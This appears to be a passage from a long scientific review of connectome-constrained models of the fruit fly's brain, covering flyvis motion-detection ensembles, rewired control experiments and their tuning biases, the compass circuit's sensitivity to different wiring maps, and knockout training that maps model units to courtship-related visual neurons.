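The task error is the average distance between the predicted arrow and the true one. The group with the wrong direction does only 0.4% worse than the correct group, and the group with no preference does 1.1% worse. These percentages make the groups look a little more alike than they are, because the task is hard and even a useless model can score fairly well. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports an error of 5.77 for predicting no motion anywhere. The correct group improves on this by 0.473. The group with the wrong direction achieves 96% of that improvement (0.454), and the group with no preference achieves 87%.

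The upward and downward groups differ in how two types of inhibitory cell respond to light and dark. A T4c cell receives excitation at the centre of its receptive field and inhibition from Mi4 cells on the upper side and Mi9 cells on the lower side. In the fly, Mi4 prefers light and Mi9 prefers dark, so a moving bright edge triggers inhibition from above. In the downward group, these preferences are swapped, so the edge triggers inhibition from below.

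The detector that Barlow and Levick proposed shows why this reverses the preferred direction. Let L, C and U be points at the lower side, centre and upper side, each equal to 1 when a bright spot is there and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of cell are then roughly:

Upward group: C(t) × (1 − U(t−1))

Downward group: C(t) × (1 − L(t−1))

A spot moving up reaches L at step 1, C at step 2 and U at step 3. At step 2, the first detector gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the spot hasn't yet reached U. The second gives 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, because the spot has just left L. If the spot moves down, the first detector gives 0 and the second gives 1. The connections are the same in both cases.

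Training can swap the preferences because it sets the strength of each type of connection. If some of a cell's inputs are stronger in light and others are stronger in dark, the relative strengths of their connections determine whether the cell prefers light or dark.

The swap barely affects performance because the decoder, which relies mainly on T4 cells, is trained along with the network. If T4c signals downward motion, the decoder can learn to interpret its activity that way. The film clips don't favour the fly's arrangement, because they are randomly flipped and rotated, which makes upward and downward motion equally common. In a fly, the cells that receive T4c's signals have fixed roles, so swapping its direction would make the animal respond to downward motion as if it were upward.

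The upward and downward groups may well use the same algorithm. Both compare a central signal with a delayed inhibitory one, and if T4d, the subtype for downward motion, is also reversed, both compute the same set of motion signals. They would still differ in which cell computes which signal, so at least one group cannot be a component match. This mismatch arose even though every connection was fixed and every unit was named after a real cell type.

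The fifty models, which *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) calls "50 independently trained brains", differ from one another in ways that individual flies do not. In flies, T4c cells consistently prefer upward motion.

Referee 1 thought the spread among the models was a potentially serious limitation, because knowing the wiring and the task was not enough to find the mechanism even in such a well-studied circuit. The referee also objected to the abstract's claim that measurements of connectivity alone could predict neural activity. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that the wiring and the task are unlikely to identify a unique model in general, and changed the claim to refer to the activity underlying "a specified neural computation". But they disagreed that the limitation was serious. They argued that any neuron might have any tuning without the models, and that the ensemble narrows this to a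 handful of specific possibilities that experimenters can test.

One recording can then narrow the possibilities for several cells. If a researcher keeps only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion, the remaining models also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Measuring Mi4 or Mi9 would likewise reveal T4c's preferred direction. Biologists already knew all three cells' preferences, so the example shows that the method can work but doesn't test it on a cell whose preference was unknown.

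A cell type called TmY3 offers a proper test because nobody had published its tuning. It receives no input from the known motion detectors, T4 and T5, so if it detects motion, it must do so independently of them. The ensemble split into four groups, and TmY3 detected direction in two of them. Only one group consistently gave Mi9 its known preference for dark, and in that group TmY3 responded to bright edges moving downwards or from front to back. When two referees asked for an experiment, Lappalainen and colleagues, who work in computational laboratories, replied that unpublished work by Michael Reiser's group at Janelia hinted that TmY3 does respond to motion, but that the full picture was more complex.

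### Whether the best performers are the most realistic

If models that performed better reliably had more realistic neurons, researchers could identify the right group of models without recording from the fly's neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues found some evidence for this link. The correct T4c group had the lowest average error, and across all fifty models, those with lower error tended to predict more accurately the direction selectivity of T4, T5 and their inputs. The correlation was 0.60, so differences in performance accounted for about 36% of the variation in the accuracy of these predictions.

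*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026) cast doubt on this use of task error. It describes new ensembles trained under nominally identical conditions and compared with recordings from the fly's motion pathway. The models again performed about equally well, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning that experimenters measured. Small changes in error could reorder the groups.

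This is not surprising, given a gap of only 0.019 between the upward and downward groups. The task also gives the correct group no obvious advantage, since a decoder can interpret either direction. Lappalainen's doctoral dissertation, *From Connectome to Computation* (2026), says that the best-performing groups "typically" matched the data, a more cautious claim than the original paper's ranking might suggest. It recommends combining the groups with a few recordings, which look necessary after the retraining study. Anyone who draws conclusions from a single flyvis model should also check that they hold in others, which is one of the tests in *FlyHack* (2026).

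### What the wiring contributes

To find out which parts of the wiring map mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues trained further ensembles with some of the information removed, leaving training to supply the missing values. Predicting whether cells prefer light or dark required information on which cell types connect and whether they excite or inhibit, but not on the number of synapses. Predicting how strongly T4 and T5 respond to direction required a map of which individual cells connect, column by column, but not whether the connections excite or inhibit or how many synapses they have. Only the version with all this information and training on motion reliably predicted which direction each subtype prefers.

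The version constrained only by which cell types connect had 11,593 free parameters, compared with 734 in the fully constrained models, and estimated motion marginally better than they did. But it predicted the neurons' activity poorly. An ordinary image-processing network with 414,666 parameters, whose units have no counterparts in the fly, estimated motion much better than either. Choosing among these networks by performance would therefore have favoured those less like the fly's mechanism.

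Among models in one ensemble, task performance can therefore be a rough guide to how closely a model's mechanisms match the fly's, but it can be a bad guide across different kinds of model. The extra parameters give a network more ways to do the task, most of which the fly does not use.

At Referee 1's request, Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how precisely they needed to know the cell types. Giving the four T4 subtypes the same parameters, and likewise the four T5 subtypes, did not make the predictions worse. Reducing all the cell types to three classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as those from models with random parameters. A wiring map without a good classification of cell types would therefore be much less useful for this method, which could be a problem in animals whose neurons are harder to classify than a fly's.

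Referee 4 had asked for a trained network with the same general wiring statistics as the fly's but different connections. The team responded with the versions that left out parts of the map. Those versions show that the omitted information helps, but they aren't rewired controls, because training could in principle recover the fly's own connections, whereas a rewired network's incorrect connections are fixed. The comparison therefore leaves open how closely a different wiring pattern of the same sparseness could have matched the recordings.

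### The choice of task

Lappalainen and colleagues also had to decide what the circuit was for. Referee 4 doubted that the wiring could predict the function of individual neurons if the result depended on this choice. In response, the team trained the same network to reproduce its own input, a task that needs no comparison over time. Trained this way, the network predicted the neurons' tuning no better than one with random parameters.

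In *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* (2024), Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks with the fly's wiring on a wider range of visual tasks. The networks learned many of them, but only tasks that involved detecting motion reliably gave accurate predictions of direction selectivity. The choice of images mattered much less. Synthetic scenes with varied statistics gave similar results to realistic scenes, which Pei and colleagues had expected to improve the predictions.

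The models' success therefore depends partly on decades of earlier research that identified this as a motion circuit. Knowing this isn't enough to determine which of the 64 cell types detect motion, or whether they respond to bright or dark edges, so the models' predictions are still informative. But a network can learn tasks that its circuit doesn't perform in the animal. If a circuit's function were unknown, success at a task wouldn't show that the animal uses the circuit for that task, and training on the wrong task could give misleading predictions about the circuit's neurons.

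Even training on the right task may fit some cells better than others. Because the decoder relied mainly on T4, Referee 4 suspected that training had shaped T4 well and neglected T5, and asked whether excluding T4 from the decoder would improve T5. Lappalainen and colleagues replied by discussing the task of reproducing the input, which doesn't answer that question. In the final round of review, Referee 4 still listed the difference between T4 and T5 as unexplained.

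### Recovering a network from its connections

The fly's visual system is only one circuit, and its wiring is unusually regular. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks whose internal activity they knew completely, to learn when it should work on other circuits.

The researchers first trained networks with six hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits, and removed connections until a chosen percentage remained. They made 25 networks for each percentage. They then treated each network as a brain with a known wiring map and built a copy with the same connections and signs. They gave the copy random connection strengths and trained it on the same digits. They then showed both networks 10,000 images and compared each sampled unit with its counterpart.

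The median correlation between counterparts was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections remained, and 0.38 when 80% remained. On average, a unit has about 13 incoming connections from the previous layer at 10% and about 102 at 80%. The sparser copies therefore have far fewer connection strengths to learn, and Lappalainen and colleagues argue that they also have fewer ways to do the task.

In a second test, each copy also received an estimate of each connection's strength, with errors of up to 50%. The median correlation then exceeded 0.9 at every level of sparseness. Referee 2 saw little point in this test, because training penalised the copies for moving away from roughly correct values. That is a fair objection to using the test to judge the role of the task, but the test does show that rough measurements of connection strength would be very useful if anyone could obtain them for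 a real brain.

Referee 2 raised a more important objection to the first test. In a densely connected network, most units in a layer have nearly the same connections, so units could swap roles without changing what the network does. Comparing units with the same label would then give a low correlation even if the two networks worked the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that the pattern of connections still identifies each unit unless every unit connects to every other, and they removed the fully connected case from the graph. They also withdrew a claim that networks of different sparseness must use different computations, because they had no proof.

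This reply only partly answers the objection. A unit in a network with 80% connectivity has its own pattern of connections, but that pattern may constrain its role very little. The low correlation is good evidence that component matches become rarer in dense networks, but weaker evidence about algorithmic matches, which could remain even if units swapped roles.

The fly's visual network is on the favourable side of this comparison. Only 604 (about 14%) of the 4,225 possible pairings between its 65 modelled cell types are connected, and synapse counts give some information about relative strength. Lappalainen and colleagues credit both features for flyvis's success. But the digit test was easier than modelling a fly in one respect, because the original network and its copy used the same equations and came from the same training method. The fly's neurons have properties that flyvis leaves out,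 and they did not acquire their connection strengths by learning to estimate motion in an animated film.

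## Control experiments on models built from the fly's wiring

Comparing a model with a rewired control tests whether the fly's wiring explains the model's success, but the result can depend on how modellers build the control and tune both networks.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) initially found an apparent advantage for the fly's wiring. It compared two versions of flyvis with the same numbers of neurons, connections and trainable parameters, one with the fly's wiring and the other with random connections. Both learned to identify the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring.

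However, both networks had started with parameters from a model already trained on the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started them from the same random values instead, the fly network lost its advantage, and the random network's error was 0.002 lower. The fly network had also been much less active, which could have made it look more efficient. This difference in activity shrank with the random starting values and disappeared when Dhiman used a control in which each neuron kept its original number of inputs and outputs.

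The experiment covers only the very beginning of learning. Dhiman compared the networks after five and ten training steps, whereas the published flyvis models trained for about 250,000. After five steps from a random start, the errors were all close to 0.5. If the software averaged the error over the two output coordinates, as is standard, a network that always output zero would also score 0.5. In that case, neither network had learned much about direction, and a tie is weak evidence about which wiring is better for learning it.

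### How to build a rewired control

The usual method picks two connections, A→B and C→D, and exchanges their targets to give A→D and C→B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs, but many such swaps scramble which neurons are connected. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues tested how many swaps this takes in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*. In a network of bacterial genes, the number of a common three-part pattern settled after about one swap per connection. They found that about 100 attempted swaps per connection were more than adequate for many networks.

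Dhiman made 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap changes two connections, so at least about two thirds of the fly's connections stayed in place. The control may have matched the fly's wiring partly because it kept most of that wiring.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, made five swaps per connection, leaving only about 0.6% of the original connections, and trained the networks for much longer. Their network with the wiring of the male fly's nervous system solved 92.77% of new addition problems, compared with 67.93% for rewired networks. On a second task, matching descriptions to sequences of touches on the legs, the network with the fly's wiring scored 61.59% and the rewired networks scored 44.17%. Guessing would score about 17%.

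These networks are not models of how a fly thinks, because flies don't do arithmetic and Cho and colleagues trained the strength of every connection from scratch. The results suggest that the fly's wiring has some useful feature that the rewired networks lack, but they don't identify it. About 30% of connections in the fly's wiring are matched by one running the opposite way, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. Rewiring also shortened the average route from the senses to the output from 2.55 steps to 1.38.

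Side effects of rewiring can decide a comparison. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) compares evolved populations of simulated animals that foraged by smell, some with a compressed version of the fly's brain and others with rewired copies of it. The rewired populations ended up fitter. But standard rewiring had also raised the share of smell-receptor output that goes straight to the neurons that command movement from 0.012% to about 10.6%, giving the rewired animals a shortcut from smell to movement.

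When Park kept every connection that left a sensory group or entered a motor group and rewired only the rest, the average difference in fitness between the fly's wiring and the rewired versions almost disappeared. Adding the standard controls' shortcut to the fly's wiring made it fitter in all ten runs, and strengthening the shortcut steadily raised average fitness from 2.37 to 2.93. The standard controls had therefore mainly tested whether a shortcut helps in this simulated world, which reveals little about whether the rest of the fly's wiring matters.

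The length of the connections can also matter. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained networks to tell circles from stars. Networks with the fly's wiring were right 64% of the time and freely rewired networks 70%, but the rewired ones joined many distant neurons and needed far more wire. Controls that kept the fly's mix of short and long connections did slightly worse than the fly's wiring. Another control, which had the same total length of wire as the fly but in fewer, longer connections, did better than the fly's wiring. Correig-Fraga and colleagues' conclusion that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for a given total length of wire is therefore too strong.

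A control is easier to interpret when it changes only one thing. In their simulation of the brain and nerve cord, Minnick and colleagues found that bitter taste reduced the firing rate of the feeding neuron MN9 from 1.9 to 0.76 spikes a second. When they shuffled only the outgoing connections of the bitter-sensing neurons, the rate returned to 1.93. The suppression therefore depends on where those neurons send their signals.

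### Tuning that favours the real wiring

Even a well-built control can lose unfairly, because the modeller has to choose the physiological parameters for both networks. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu of the University of Virginia compares three ways to do this:

- **Shared tuning:** adjust the parameters until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values in the control.
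- **Separate tuning:** find the best values for each wiring, then compare the best results.
- **Constrained tuning:** tune each wiring separately, but only within the range that measurements from flies allow.

Suppose the real wiring scores 0.9 when neurons are hard to excite and 0.6 when they are easy to excite, and the control scores the reverse. With shared tuning, the modeller settles on neurons that are hard to excite, and the real wiring scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. With separate tuning, both score 0.9. If recordings show that the fly's neurons are easy to excite, the control scores higher under constrained tuning, 0.9 to 0.6.

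Liu proves that shared tuning favours the real wiring whenever the two wirings are in fact equally good. Let R be the real wiring's score at a randomly chosen setting of the parameters and N the control's score, and suppose that exchanging the labels would not change any of the probabilities. The modeller keeps only the settings at which R reaches a pass mark c. Among settings where both wirings pass, each is ahead equally often and the differences cancel. Where only the real wiring passes, it is always ahead. The settings where only the control passes would balance these, but the modeller has thrown them away. The average advantage of the real wiring over the settings that remain is therefore

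E[R − N | R ≥ c] ≥ 0

and it is zero only if the two wirings always pass or fail together.

If the scores follow a bell curve, this false advantage is σ(1 − ρ)λ, where σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ rises as fewer settings pass. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage is 0.04 if half of the settings pass and 0.09 if a tenth do. The false advantage is therefore larger for a task that works only in a narrow range of settings.

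Liu measured the bias by comparing pairs of shuffled networks and labelling one of each pair "real". Neither network had the fly's real wiring, but the one labelled "real" did better on average, by about 0.016 in a model of the mushroom body and by up to 0.18 in a model of the fly's compass.

A test on flyvis shows that training produces a similar bias. Liu rotated the model's wiring by 180 degrees. With the same parameters, the rotated network computes the same motion signals in rotated form, so a decoder that rotates them back can typically come within 0.07 of the original error. With the original decoder, however, the rotated network's error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.77 for predicting no motion. A second control scrambled the spatial layout of the connections between each pair of cell types. This should damage the network, but its error was only 5.74. Sharing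 the original network's tuning therefore made a harmless change look worse than a harmful one. Another 20,000 training steps narrowed the gap but did not correct the order. Dhiman's first comparison had the same problem, since both networks inherited parameters from the fly's wiring.

The mushroom-body model shows what this means for claims about biology. It learns 60 odours one after another, each paired with reward or punishment, and Liu scored how accurately it remembered them at the end. In the fly, the dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment mostly act on different output neurons. One control mixed the two groups' targets. The other shuffled the outgoing connections among Kenyon cells. The table gives the real wiring's accuracy minus the control's:

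| Feature of the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of the Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The benefit of separate dopamine signals holds in all three comparisons. The benefit of the Kenyon cells' outputs reverses, because it depends on the share of active cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype, whose outputs are less useful for learning than average in this model. Shuffling spreads the subtypes' outputs evenly, so the shuffled wiring does about equally well whatever the mix. The real wiring outperforms it when α′β′ cells make up less than about 15% of the active cells, and appears to do worse above about 22%.

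α′β′ cells are 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and the easiest to excite, so their share of the active cells should be higher than that. Constrained tuning allowed only such values. Calcium imaging suggests a much higher share. On average, an odour activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells, or roughly 275, 177 and 174 cells, which makes the α′β′ share about 44%.

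At shares near this value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings, and its accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The shuffled version learned at 34% of the settings. Since flies do learn odours with the real wiring, the model most likely lacks something the fly has. Tuning the model until it worked would have hidden this, because the tuning selects a mix of active cells that the imaging rules out.

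Simulated flies found far more odour sources with the real wiring than with rewired connections, but Minnick and colleagues gave both networks the same parameters, including a constant tuned on another fly's real wiring. Tuning each network separately might narrow the gap.

### Walking rhythm and coordination

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, found something that only the real wiring did, even after they tuned every network separately. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with connection strengths fixed by synapse counts, and stimulated DNg100, the neuron that starts forward walking. For each fly they built 30 rewired networks, the strictest of which kept the number of connections between cells from each leg and developmental group. They then tried 132 combinations of three parameters on every network and chose the combination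 that made opposing muscle groups alternate most strongly.

Simulated networks could produce a rhythm without the fly's real wiring. In one fly, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the network with the real wiring, and in the other fly, 14 were. The rhythm that Pugliese and colleagues found in a similar simulation is therefore not good evidence that the exact wiring matters, although the fly may still use the three-neuron circuit to which they traced that rhythm.

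Alternation between opposing muscles did depend on the wiring. To walk, a fly must relax the muscles that bend a joint while contracting those that straighten it. Guan and colleagues scored each pair of opposing muscle groups by the correlation between their motor neurons' activity, with the sign reversed. Perfect alternation therefore scored 1 and perfect synchrony −1, while pairs in which either group was barely active scored 0. The real wiring averaged 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while the best of the 30 rewired networks reached 0.14 and 0.08.

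The reason is that the rewired networks all lacked a feature of the fly's motor neuron connections. In the fly, a neuron that excites one muscle group tends to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described this arrangement in other animals more than a century ago. When Guan and colleagues exchanged inputs between opposing groups at the same joint, the score fell below zero, but exchanging inputs within a group preserved at least 81% of the score.

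This result is strong evidence about the model, but nobody has yet checked it against recordings from walking flies. It also depends on the assumption that glutamate inhibits these neurons. In shorter simulations where glutamate was excitatory, the real wiring no longer had an advantage over the controls that kept the developmental groups.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar result for the brain of a fly larva. It compares a model of the larva's wiring with 1,000 rewired copies. The number and strength of each neuron's connections accounted for the network's overall response, but the exact wiring determined how inputs travelled through it.

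### Ordinary image networks as a control

Another kind of control replaces the whole model with one that has no fly wiring. Aashish Dhawan's *FlyHack* compares the fifty flyvis models with convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, that were trained on the same film to estimate motion.

Flyvis models and convolutional networks both show an illusion called reverse-phi. When a striped pattern moves in small jumps and swaps light and dark at every jump, flies and people see it moving backwards. At one combination of stripe width and speed, 46 of the 50 flyvis models output backward motion. All ten of the small and medium-sized convolutional networks did the same at a different combination, so showing the illusion is not evidence of a fly-like mechanism.

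The geometry of the stripes helps explain this. Suppose the pattern repeats every 30 degrees and jumps 4 degrees to the right. Swapping light and dark has the same effect as shifting the stripes by another 15 degrees, half a cycle. The new picture looks like the old one moved 19 degrees to the right or, equally, 11 degrees to the left. The leftward match is closer, so many different motion detectors will signal leftward motion.

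The flyvis models did not reproduce the fly's response to a second illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern in which brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply, and silencing their T4 and T5 cells greatly reduces this response. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would signal motion in the direction that flies turn, and that the direction would reverse with a mirror-image pattern. Only three models responded correctly to each version, and no flyvis model or convolutional network responded correctly to both. The typical response in flyvis was less than 3% of its response to real motion.

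The failure may come from the training task. Signalling motion in a still picture is an error, so training a network to estimate motion accurately would discourage it. Dhawan did not test this explanation. The result still shows that flyvis can match many recordings of the fly's motion pathway but fail to reproduce a behaviour that depends on that pathway.

### Searching for the circuit inside flyvis

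AI researchers have developed attribution methods to find the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour. These methods estimate how much each connection matters, with less computation than disabling connections one by one. Flyvis has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could also disable each type in turn and compare the estimates with the measured effects.

The measured effect of removing a connection depends on what replaces its signal. Suppose one connection always delivers a signal of 5, while another alternates between 0 and 2. Replacing each signal with zero makes the first connection look more important, because the receiving cell loses 5 units. Replacing each signal with its own average makes the first look irrelevant, because its average is also 5. The second now matters, because the cell no longer receives its changes. Dhawan tried both replacements and a third,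 the signal from a different moving pattern. For each model, only about six connections were in the top 20 by effect under all three.

Dhawan replaced signals with averages and tested an attribution method that assumed they were replaced with zero. The method still identified important connections. Given one of the true top 20 and one other connection, it ranked the important one higher about 93% of the time. But its ranking of all 604 connections had a correlation of only 0.13 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adapting the method to use averages raised these figures to 97% and 0.87, though its top 20 still contained only about 13 of the true top 20. Anyone who reports "the circuit" for a behaviour therefore has to state what replaced the removed parts.

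The results also depended on the model. Dhawan looked for small groups of cell types that could preserve the direction tuning of at least six of the eight subtypes of T4 and T5. Starting from a core of 21 types, the search added up to 15 more, one at a time. It succeeded in 25 of the 50 models. Mi1 was in all 25 successful groups, but Mi4 was in only 17 and Mi9 in 16. Activating only the cell types in the motion pathway known from anatomy was enough in just four models.

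Silencing T4 and T5 also affected the models differently. Dhawan tested each model on eight moving patterns with these cells silenced and checked whether it responded as it had before. Forty models did so for at most two patterns, but two models did so for six. T4 and T5 supply 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs, so a changed response could mean either that the model needs these cells to compute motion or that its decoder has lost inputs it normally uses.

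Dhawan's search measured tuning relative to each model, not to the fly. Across the fifty models, 190 of the 400 preferred directions of T4 and T5 were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten models with the lowest recorded task error, 51 of 80 were that close. This agrees with the split found earlier among T4c cells, so a circuit found in one flyvis model may be organised around cells whose preferred directions don't match the fly's.

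### One compass and nine versions of its wiring

None of the experiments so far tests the wiring map itself. The fly's compass provides a way to test how much the choice of map matters, because several maps include it. The compass is a ring of neurons with a single bump of activity, whose position represents the direction the fly is facing. The bump persists in the dark, so the circuit has to store the heading.

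How much the real wiring helps depends on how flexible the training is. When Liu varied only six parameters for the whole circuit, the real wiring held a bump of activity at 42% of the settings, and the fully rewired circuits never did. Ali Ashraf Yad had earlier trained a separate strength for each neuron. The real wiring then remembered headings with a typical error of 1.7 degrees, but it beat only 24 of 30 rewired networks, which could easily be chance. Networks trained on heavily shuffled wiring could also remember headings, but they represented them internally on a distorted loop rather than the round ring used by networks with the real wiring.

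Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, collected nine versions of the compass circuit. Four came from different flies. The other five were alternative reconstructions of three of those flies, made with different software for detecting synapses, at a different stage of correction, or with a different rule for dropping weak connections. Yad and Nabila scored the difference between two versions from 0 (the same pattern of connections) to 1 (no overlap). For one fly, versions made with different synapse-detection software differed by 0.084 or 0.090, depending on the comparison. The two most similar flies differed by only 0.108. Much of the difference between two connectomes may therefore come from the software.

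Yad and Nabila then trained 40 networks on the four flies' wiring. The 36 that learned the task held a heading with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. But when the researchers made every connection in a sample of these networks 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees.

A single unit that feeds back on itself shows how such a small change can do so much damage. If the unit multiplies its activity by exactly 1 at each step, it can store any value indefinitely. If it multiplies by 0.99, only 37% of the value remains after 100 steps, and at 1.01 the value grows to 2.7 times its original size. Training had tuned the compass networks close to this balance, and almost any change to the wiring disrupted it.

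None of the networks worked on another fly's wiring. Their typical errors were 82 to 92 degrees, about the same as the 90 degrees expected from guessing. A network could even fail on a second map of the same fly. For the male fly, adding back weak connections that one database had removed raised the error to between 13 and 74 degrees.

Yad and Nabila also trained networks with random disturbances to make them more robust, then moved the networks to a new map and readjusted about 30 parameters, one for each cell type. This reduced the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees when the maps differed only in which weak connections they included. With different synapse-detection software, the error fell only from 83 to 61 degrees, and with a different fly, from 88 to 57. Conclusions drawn from a model trained on one map therefore need checking on another, preferably of the same animal.

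The networks stopped working after even small changes, so the failed transfers don't show that different flies use incompatible mechanisms. This fragility is better evidence that the trained networks differ from the fly. Individual flies' synapses surely vary by more than 1%, yet their compasses work. In recordings from 15 flies, the compass drifted gradually in darkness and much less when the fly could see a bright landmark. The fly's compass may therefore tolerate some error and correct it by sight, or it may have some process that keeps its synapses in balance. The trained networks hold a heading almost perfectly, but they have neither visual correction nor a balancing process.

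## Measurements that narrow down the mechanism

Recording from one cell type, T4c, was enough to pick out the flyvis models that were also right about Mi4 and Mi9. Silencing experiments can also rule out wrong mechanisms, even without neural recordings.

### Silencing cell types in courting males

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, studied how male flies use vision during courtship. A courting male chases the female and sings to her by vibrating his wings. About 200 types of neuron carry visual signals from his optic lobes to his central brain. Cowley and colleagues worked on a large group of these, the LC neurons, which include 57 known types.

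The team used split-GAL4 lines to silence 23 LC types one at a time (two of the lines each silenced a pair of closely related types, counted as one type). They put each male with a female for up to half an hour, filmed the pair from above and recorded his song with 16 microphones. They recorded 459 pairs, with 13 to 24 for each silenced type and 75 with unsilenced males.

Silencing one LC type usually changed courtship only a little. Males without working LC10a neurons stayed 1.03 mm further from the female on average than normal males, and males without working LC6 neurons stayed 2.15 mm closer. Blind males stayed 4.80 mm further away than sighted males. No single LC type therefore accounts for what vision contributes to courtship.

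Cowley and colleagues then trained a network to predict a male's behaviour from the last ten video frames of what he saw, about 300 milliseconds, reconstructed from the positions of the two flies. The network's early layers process these images and pass the result to 23 units, one for each silenced type. The later layers turn the activity of those units into six outputs: the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the probabilities of three kinds of song. The early and late layers do not follow the fly's anatomy, so a component match is possible only for the 23 units in the middle.

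Cowley and colleagues arbitrarily assigned each unit to a cell type before training. Whenever a training example came from a male with silenced LC6 neurons, the program set the LC6 unit to zero, and it handled males with other silenced cell types in the same way. For normal males, it left all the units on. The researchers call this knockout training. The network has to predict the behaviour of each group of silenced males without using the unit that stands for their silenced neurons.

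A small example shows why this helps. Suppose that a male's speed is s + p, where s depends on how large the female looks and p on where she is. Cell type X carries s and cell type Y carries p, so a male without X moves at speed p and a male without Y at speed s. A model adds the activity of two units, x and y. If it learns only from normal males, it has to satisfy one equation:

x + y = s + p

The fly's solution, x = s and y = p, satisfies this. So do x = p and y = s, and also x = 3s and y = p − 2s. Knockout training adds an equation for each silenced type:

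y = p (with x set to zero)

x = s (with y set to zero)

Only the fly's solution satisfies all three.

Silencing thus removes much of the freedom to mix units that the matrix T represented for linear systems. Some freedom remains, because later layers can rescale a unit's activity or reverse its sign. If x were −s instead of s and the next layer multiplied it by −1, the behaviour would not change, whether the unit was active or silenced. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a cell type becomes more or less active when its preferred stimulus appears.

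They first tried knockout training on artificial networks whose internal activity they knew. In a network with eight units, it recovered the activity of the units that mattered to the output, but not of two that contributed little. In a network with 16 units, they silenced only eight, and it recovered the activity of most of those. The second test is closer to the fly experiments, in which more than half of the LC types were never silenced.

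### Comparing the courtship model with recordings

The network learned from behaviour alone, so recordings from LC neurons were a fair test of it. Cowley and colleagues recorded from five of the silenced types, in four to six males each. Each male walked on a floating ball with his head fixed in place and watched a simulated female change size, position and angle on a screen. They showed the network the same sequences and compared each recorded cell type with the one unit assigned to it before training.

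The measure of fit was R², the share of the variation in a response that a prediction accounts for, corrected for noise in the recordings. A perfect prediction would score 1, and the knockout network averaged about 0.35.

For comparison, they trained two other networks with the same design on the same data, including the behaviour of the silenced males, but without specifying which neurons were silenced in each male. One network had a randomly chosen unit set to zero for each example from a silenced male, and the other kept all its units on. Both predicted the recordings significantly worse than the knockout network did.

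The networks were much harder to tell apart by behaviour. All three predicted a male's forward speed from frame to frame with an R² of about 0.5. The knockout network did better than the one with random removals in eight of ten training runs and better than the one with no removals in five, and the differences were small. The knockout network had a clearer advantage in predicting how average behaviour differed between the silenced groups, which is closer to what it had learned from.

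When Cowley and colleagues predicted each recorded cell type from the best weighted mixture of all 23 units, the knockout network's R² rose to about 0.65, and the other two networks did about as well. Ordinary training on behaviour had therefore given all three networks similar information about the female, but the networks without labels for the silenced types had spread it over their units in ways that did not correspond to the fly's cell types. Behaviour alone was enough to learn much of what the LC neurons represent as a group, and the silencing experiments helped to show what each type represents.

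The score of 0.35 probably overstates how well the model matches the recordings. It comes from a single run, which Cowley and colleagues picked out of ten because it predicted both behaviour and the recordings well. Their scoring ignored differences in sign and size, and it allowed a smoothing filter fitted to each recording. The five cell types were also favourable cases, because the team chose them partly for the effect that silencing them had on courtship. The comparison between networks is stronger evidence, because the scoring was the same for each and knockout training still gave higher scores when the team pooled all ten runs.

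Some of the remaining error may arise because a male chasing a female is in a different state from one held still in front of a screen, and the neurons' responses depend on that state. The model's responses for LC12 were often wrong, but the ten knockout networks also differed from one another on this cell type. Such differences are a useful warning because they can be seen before anyone makes a recording.

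The silenced males also saw different scenes from those normal males saw. A male whose LC9 neurons are silenced spends much less time near the female, so she looks small to him for much of the session, and any network that has learned that males sing at close range will predict less singing. This is probably why the network with random removals predicted the groups' average movements almost as well as the knockout network did. Cowley and colleagues suggest using virtual reality to show all the males the same scenes.

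Silencing one cell type at a time can also miss types that substitute for each other. If either of two types is enough to keep a male on course, silencing only one doesn't change his behaviour, so the experiment can't show that either is involved. Silencing the 23 types two at a time would solve this for pairs of types, but there are 253 combinations. With as many flies per condition as in the original experiment, testing them all would take more than 4,000 pairs of courting flies.

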